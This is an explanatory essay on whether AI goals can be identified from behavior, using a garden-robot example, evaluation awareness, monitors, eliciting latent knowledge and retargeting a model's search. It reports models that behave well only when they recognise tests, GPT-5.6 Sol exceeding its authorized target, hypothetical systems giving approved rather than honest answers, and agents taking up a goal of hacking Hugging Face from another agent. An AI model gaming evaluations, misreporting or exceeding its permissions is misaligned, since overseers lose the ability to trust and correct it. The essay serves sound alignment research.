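According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the model's internal signals associated with being tested made it more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power.

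This limits what a tester can conclude from good results. Suppose she thinks one model in ten behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If the model she is testing recognizes all thousand of her tests, a perfect score leaves her estimate at one in ten, because both kinds of model would get it. If the model fails to recognize 50 of them, and the bad kind misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognize, a perfect score would practically rule out the bad kind. Only the unrecognized tests help her tell the two kinds apart, and she may not know how many there were.

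Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't solve this. The testing organization Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that the drop might mean only that the awareness had become harder to see. METR (2026), another testing group, wrote that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since the models may have learned to avoid detection.

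In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its authorized target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A tester who sees a model only in tests that it recognizes as tests can't tell what it does at other times. A variable can satisfy mediation and redundancy perfectly over those tests and have no connection with the model's behavior elsewhere.

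### A direct test

To test for a single goal variable, a researcher could train 800 copies of one open-weight model, 100 for each of eight planted goals. The goal would then have an entropy of 3 bits. The 56 models from the audit would be enough for a pilot, since their makers have released them.

She would sample several kinds of behavior: choices between tasks that the copy must then carry out, long pieces of writing, tool use over many steps, and work taken over from another agent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that recognizing a test matters less when the test has no obviously right answer, so she should prefer such situations. She should also rebuild some situations from records of ordinary use, to see whether the results hold outside obvious tests.

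Each observable should be a large batch of one kind of behavior. If every batch contained all the kinds, a model with one goal for its choices and an unrelated goal for its work with tools would pass the test, because each batch would reveal both goals. The experimenter should also randomly reassign habits such as tone of voice for each batch, so that they don't create correlations between batches.

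To estimate redundancy, she trains a program to guess the planted goal from a single batch, then tests it on unseen copies. Its score is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the true goal. With enough copies, this score can't fall below the true redundancy error, so a score of 0.2 bits means an error of at most about 0.2 bits. A high score is weaker evidence of a large error, because a better program might score lower, so she should try several methods. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), a robotics paper, estimates a redundancy score in three ways. The estimates differ in size but rank its data sets in the same order.

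For mediation, she gives a second program pairs of batches, such as one of choices and one of work with tools. Half of the pairs come from a single copy, and half from two different copies with the same planted goal. If the goal accounts for everything the batches share, no program can tell which pairs are which, and its average score L, calculated as before, can't fall below 1 bit. If it does fall below, then

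ε_med ≥ 2(1 − L).

A program that compared the usual routes would score about 0.69 bits for the robot by the pond. That score would prove that the mediation error is at least 0.62 bits, but the true error is almost 1 bit. She should include some copies with a fixed habit of this kind to check that her program can detect the habit.

She should set the largest acceptable error in advance, perhaps at 0.3 bits, a tenth of the goal's entropy. The results would count against a single goal variable if the goal were easy to read from choices but every method she tried left nearly 3 bits of uncertainty about the goal after a large batch of work with tools. They would also count against one if the second program could still match batches from the same copy well enough to prove an error above 0.3 bits. In that case, she should look for what else the batches share, since the training method may have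 left its own traces.

Planted goals are a favorable case, because somebody chose them to be distinct and trained each copy to have one. If they fail the test, she has little reason to expect better from goals that arise by accident. If they pass, she can repeat the test on models without planted goals, by fitting a variable to their choices and checking whether it also accounts for their other behavior. Even if those models pass, the variable could be a goal or the mirror image of one. If both errors are small in obvious tests but she can't infer the same goal from ordinary use, the variable describes only how the model behaves in tests.

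## What this would tell us about a successor's goals

The owner of the garden robot plans to replace it with one that can order seeds, move whole beds and build fences, and that knows far more about plants than she does. Before she hands over the garden, she wants to know whether the new robot will favor the roses or the tomatoes. People who train a new AI system face a similar question, and so does an AI that designs its own replacement. If goals do turn out to be natural latents of behavior, what would the owner gain?

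### An answer inside another model

She can't watch the new robot all summer, so she leaves that to a monitor, an AI that predicts the robot's behavior with whatever its network computes internally. Let G be the crop the robot favors. She thinks the two crops are equally likely, and the robot's behavior in either June or July would leave her at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about G. The monitor's internal numbers mediate between the two months with an error of 0.03 bits. By the central theorem, anyone who knows those numbers has at most

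0.03 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.05 bits

of uncertainty about G, on average. The best guess from them would be wrong at most 2.5 percent of the time.

As with the robot by the pond, her concept only has to be redundant. It can leave out the new robot's routes and other habits as long as the monitor accounts for them.

In the online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader drew the same conclusion for people and AI systems in general. If a person and an AI start with the same predictions about some future observations, and the AI then makes those observations, the person can in principle use the AI's latents to estimate what she cares about without seeing the observations herself. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't settle. The reply was that such updates would probably run into the theorem's weakness when two observers agree only approximately.

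The guarantee is also weaker when the robot surprises its owner, because the 0.05 bits is an average over everything she thinks might happen. After an event to which she gave probability q, her uncertainty could be as high as 0.05/q bits. If she thought the event less than 5 percent likely, the theorem guarantees nothing about a one-bit goal. A robot much more capable than she is will probably do many things she thought unlikely.

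### Predicting results instead of moves

The theorem also requires the owner and the monitor to make the same predictions about the robot before either sees what it does. When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about superhuman intelligence, an editor told him that no one could. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, applies the same idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, since anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did. If a spectator can only give each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance, their predictions are log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, away from those of an observer who knows which move is coming.

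Yet the spectator can be confident that Deep Blue will win. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the spectator's probabilities for Deep Blue. On any turn she assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but she would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she assumes the move has an advantage she missed, whereas she assumes an unlikely move by RandomBlue is a blunder.

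This is awkward for the theory because the definition of a natural latent starts from a single probability distribution, and the spectator's beliefs about Deep Blue's moves and about the result don't fit into one. If she could multiply out her probabilities for the moves over whole games, she would find that they describe RandomBlue. She can hold both beliefs only because that calculation is far too long for her to do.

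Abram Demski describes the same situation in *Vingean Agency*. An observer believes that another agent knows everything she knows and more. She can't foresee its actions, but she expects them to work at least as well as the best plan she can think of. To narrow down what will happen, she has to find out what it wants. She has little use for a separate list of its beliefs, since she has no reason to think they're wrong. If the new robot turns left, the garden's owner can conclude that what it wants is probably on the left.

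A reader objected that even a very intelligent agent may lack evidence that the observer has. If the owner swapped the beds last night, the robot may go to the wrong one this morning. Demski's assumption still lets the owner rule out the earlier case of a robot that hates roses and looks after them by mistake, because an agent that does at least as well as her best plan can't be planning backward.

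Vingean agency disappears once the observer understands a system well enough to predict its behavior without referring to its goals. Demski understands how ants find the food in the house and could in principle predict them this way, though it usually takes less effort to think that ants simply find food. Similarly, the old garden robot's goal became trivial for a neighbor who had read its settings.

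Results can in principle serve as the observables, because Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the chosen observables. Suppose a spectator thinks an unfamiliar chess program is equally likely to be trying to win or trying to lose, and that it succeeds in 95 percent of games. She is in the same position as the neighbor who watched the garden robot, and ten results leave her with about 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the program's goal. A grandmaster may predict the moves much better than she does, but the theorem applies to both of them as long as they give the same probabilities to the results.

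The owner and the monitor may also disagree slightly about the results. Say the owner gives the new robot a 90 percent chance of growing a good crop of whatever it favors, and the monitor, which understands the robot better, gives it 99 percent. If the monitor is right, the divergence is about 0.10 bits a season. This is tiny next to 4.3 bits a move, but as in the example of the delivery robot's detour, observers with a small average disagreement can still have very different latents.

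One reader hoped that a superintelligence would have to share people's concepts wherever it predicts only slightly better than they do. Wentworth and Lorell have that result for the version that uses program lengths, but not for the one that uses probabilities. The program-length version requires both observers to have the same records, and there are no records yet of the behavior of a successor that hasn't started work.

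Results also arrive late, sometimes after the damage is done. A chess player can lose ten games to learn a program's goal, but the new robot may have dug up the tomatoes by September. Early results are often the least informative about final goals. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could tell that it moved energy around efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Similarly, if the robot spends its first month collecting water and fertilizer, the owner learns that it is competent but almost nothing about which crop it prefers.

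### When the goal shows too late

Redundancy is harder to satisfy for a successor than for the old robot, because goals that used to lead to the same behavior can lead to different behavior once the robot has new abilities. One robot might want to keep the roses alive, while another might want to make sure that nobody can ever harm them. If they have only a watering can, both water the roses every morning, and the owner can't tell them apart. The second might fence her out of the garden if it had timber and a lock.

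She could stage a trial with a little timber in a fake garden. But AI systems often recognize tests, and good behavior in a recognized test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. She also can't stage situations that depend on things only the new robot knows how to do. The behavior she sees before she decides may therefore have a valid natural latent that leaves out the difference she cares about most.

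### Whose variable it is

A latent is part of a model. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that researchers name the factors they find in test scores and then treat them as real things behind the scores. In his view, "verbal ability" is shorthand for the fact that certain scores go together. He still thought that such variables could be useful to a scientist who had a theory about them.

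The theorem implies that "favors the roses" is slightly more than shorthand, and at least a fact about the new robot, if the robot has no memory and the contexts are fixed in advance. Its policy then determines G, as the old robot's did, here to within 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 bits.

But the goal may be spread throughout the robot, as temperature is spread throughout a gas, and the robot may not use anything like it when planning. This hardly affects prediction, but it is a serious problem for an owner who wants to change the goal, because deleting "favors the roses" from the monitor would have no effect on the robot.

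### Finding the translation

If the owner accepts all of these premises, she knows that some function maps the monitor's internal numbers to the robot's goal, but she doesn't know which one. Wentworth and Lorell grant that two agents who want to communicate "still need to do the hard work" of matching words to latents.

How hard it is to read a robot's goal from the latent depends on the latent's form. If the monitor had one variable with eight values, and the robot had one of eight goals, there would be 40,320 ways to match values to goals. Testing seven robots with different known goals would be enough to find the right match. But a real network has millions of numbers, and countless functions of them would give the right answer for every robot the owner has tested and different answers for the next one.

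According to *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), translation requires both finding the natural units inside the network and writing down the human concept in a way that people will reliably interpret correctly. Wentworth would like that description to be mathematical, since "favors the roses" could mean several things in ordinary English.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study the approach of simply asking the monitor. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about rain but have no measurements of sunshine. They want the AI to report its own best guess about the sunshine, but it might instead learn to give whatever answer they would judge correct. Both habits earn the same reward as long as the developers judge correctly, and they produce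 different answers when the developers would be wrong.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the AI's behavior is certain to produce the honest version, even if all feedback during training is correct. The proof concerns ideal agents that act optimally under every change in their environment. It doesn't show that honesty is unlikely, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the AI.

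The owner could therefore train the monitor on a thousand old robots whose settings she has read, reward it only for correct answers, and still not know whether it will answer honestly about the new one. Redundancy partly solves this, because if she can work out the goal from behavior she sees herself, the honest answer is also the one she would accept. But in that case she hardly needs the monitor. She needs it most for behavior she doesn't see or can't interpret, where the two answers can differ.

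It is also unclear whether present-day AI is the right place to try any of this. When asked about applications, Wentworth and Lorell's side of the discussion said that anyone who applies the theory directly to large language models is probably very confused about it. They want a full theory of agency first. That seems too strict for experiments like the one with planted goals, which would at least show whether the conditions ever hold. But it is a fair warning against reading a language model's goal directly from its activations.

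### What the goal is about

Suppose the owner finds the right function, and it returns "healthy roses". She still has to find out what the robot counts as healthy and what it counts as a rose.

Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's values are about latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. They care about the real things, not their estimates of them. A woman whose brother disappeared ten years ago wants him to be happy, though she may never find out whether he is. If none of her choices affect a stranger, nobody can learn from those choices how much she cares about his happiness.

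Some of the variables may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that wanted to help could adopt the person's model of the world, ghosts included, and make bad predictions, or it could use its own better model, which doesn't contain the ghosts the person cares about.

Confusing a thing with someone's estimate of it can have terrible results. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank worlds low when the news shows mass graves, but not when the killings go unreported, because they don't notice those killings in the pictures. The AI concludes that people mainly want to keep mass killings out of the news.

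The owner of the garden therefore needs two translations. The first is over the robot's behavior and gives her its goal. The second is over the garden and connects the robot's concept of a healthy rose with hers. Natural latents may be more useful for the second, since "rose" is a good candidate for a natural latent over different rose bushes. Any one bush reveals most of what they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell suggest scientists could use the theorem this way to make their concepts last. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything those parts share, a natural latent of the old theory must reappear in the new one, as Newton's gravity does in general relativity.

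A predecessor could take the same precaution by stating its successor's goal in terms of natural latents, but this has limits. The owner judges whether a bush is "healthy" by its leaves and flowers, while the robot may know of a virus that affects neither for three years and then kills the plant. The theorem guarantees only that the owner and the robot share a concept that covers the leaves and flowers. The owner has never had to decide whether an infected bush with perfect flowers counts as healthy.

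### Retargeting the search

If the new robot favors the wrong crop, the owner will want to change its goal. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* describes the last step of Wentworth's research plan, which he calls retargeting the search. Researchers would find the process an AI uses to search for plans and rewire it to aim at the concept they chose. They would probably have to repeat this throughout training, so that the AI never becomes capable while it has the wrong target.

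The proposal assumes that the AI has concepts close enough to human ones, and that its search can be given any target. Critics mostly disputed the second assumption. One pointed to the chess program Stockfish, which combines a general search with extensive knowledge about how to win. If its goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but its tables of won endgames would be useless. Strong systems may likewise get most of their strength from shortcuts that work for only one goal.

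Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide, and you get it by imagining the walls aren't there. The same trick works for any starting point and any destination. He also thought people are retargetable, and listed some of the tasks a colleague had to do at work, including finding housing for 13 people with two days' notice, moderating online debates and preparing April Fools' jokes.

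Another critic asked what would happen to the part of the colleague's mind that decides what to search for next. Wentworth would replace only the outermost target and let the system set its own subgoals. The critic found this plausible for a system built that way, but still expected real systems to rely more on specialized knowledge. The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The chess example suggests that a retargeted system would be weaker but still possible to make, since a Stockfish that collects pawns badly has still changed its goal.

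To retarget the robot, its owner would need more than the theorem provides. She would need to find the variable that actually drives the robot's planning, and there may be no such variable if the goal is spread across the robot's settings. She would also have to choose the target well. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" is easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values", but he doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that an AI's concepts of what people care about may be very fuzzy.

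A deeper objection is that value concepts may depend on the kind of mind that has them. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* raised this about love and humor, arguing that such concepts might not extend to new cases in an AI as they do in people, even if researchers could wire them in. What humans will value when they are wiser depends on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind would need an indirect target, such as whatever people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The reader doubted that an AI would learn that concept without being taught, or that anyone would know how to aim a search at it.

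The theorem gives a reason to doubt the first half of this objection. Suppose a couple's love shows in how they behave in any given month. An AI that fully accounts for what their behavior has in common from month to month must then contain a variable for that love, whatever its own mind is like and even if it doesn't feel love itself.

The second half of the objection is much stronger. A latent over the behavior of past couples doesn't determine the answer in cases unlike any of them, such as whether a person can love a perfect copy of her dead husband. People would answer that question by reflecting on it as people do, and two minds that agree about every past case may reflect differently. Another reader pointed out that sharing an architecture with people makes an AI more likely to have the right concepts, but people would still have to find those concepts and point to them. The objection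 may be less of a problem for an AI that builds a successor with its own architecture than for the humans who built the first AI.

### From a known goal to trust

If everything goes right, the owner knows that the new robot wants healthy roses and that its idea of healthy roses matches hers. Should she put it in charge of the garden?

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a drone that delivers pizza. Its goal is harmless, but if its map marks a highway as the customer's address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. The new robot could kill the roses with a fertilizer it wrongly believes is safe. Even if its beliefs are correct, it might take the neighbor's water for the roses. Knowing the goal tells the owner what the robot is trying to do, but she has to judge separately what it knows and what it is willing to sacrifice.

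She also has to decide before she knows what it will do. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, any agent that builds a more intelligent one must approve the design without knowing exactly what its successor will see, think or do. In formal work, the predecessor can therefore reason about its successor's actions only in general terms. For example, it might prove that the successor won't take any action without first checking that the roses will survive. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* names this kind of reasoning and points out that Deep Blue's programmers used it. They didn't know what moves it would make against Kasparov, but they knew from how it searched that it was trying to win.

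The programmers had an advantage over someone who only observes behavior, because they had written the search. For agents in general, the mathematics is unfinished. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who argue that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't capture the fact that an agent can't predict a smarter successor in detail. They reviewed models in which agents rely on formal proofs about their successors instead. They thought it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on proofs but knew of no better formal model.

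Demski has since approached the question through trust. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, his research program represents human progress and AI progress as two logical inductors and studies when one should trust the other. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved, and keeps revising them so that no efficient gambler could make unlimited money from it at limited risk. Unlike the observers in the theorem about translation, it can be uncertain about the consequences of what it already knows, as the chess spectator is. *We are confused about agency* suggests that trust runs in both directions. People need reasons to trust what an AI tells them, and an AI that accepts correction is in effect trusting the people who correct it.

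The goal may also change after the owner has identified it, sometimes because of outside influence. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after getting it from another AI agent rather than a human.

The change can also come from the robot itself, if it rewrites its own program or builds a replacement. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable if the way it thinks is also the way it wants to think. A robot that wants healthy roses has a reason to build robots that want the same, but it may make a mistake, as its owner might. Even rare errors add up over many successors, as they did over time for the robot whose owner sometimes switched its goal. If one robot in a hundred builds a successor that favors the other crop, the goals of the first robot and the fifty-first share only 0.10 bits of information.
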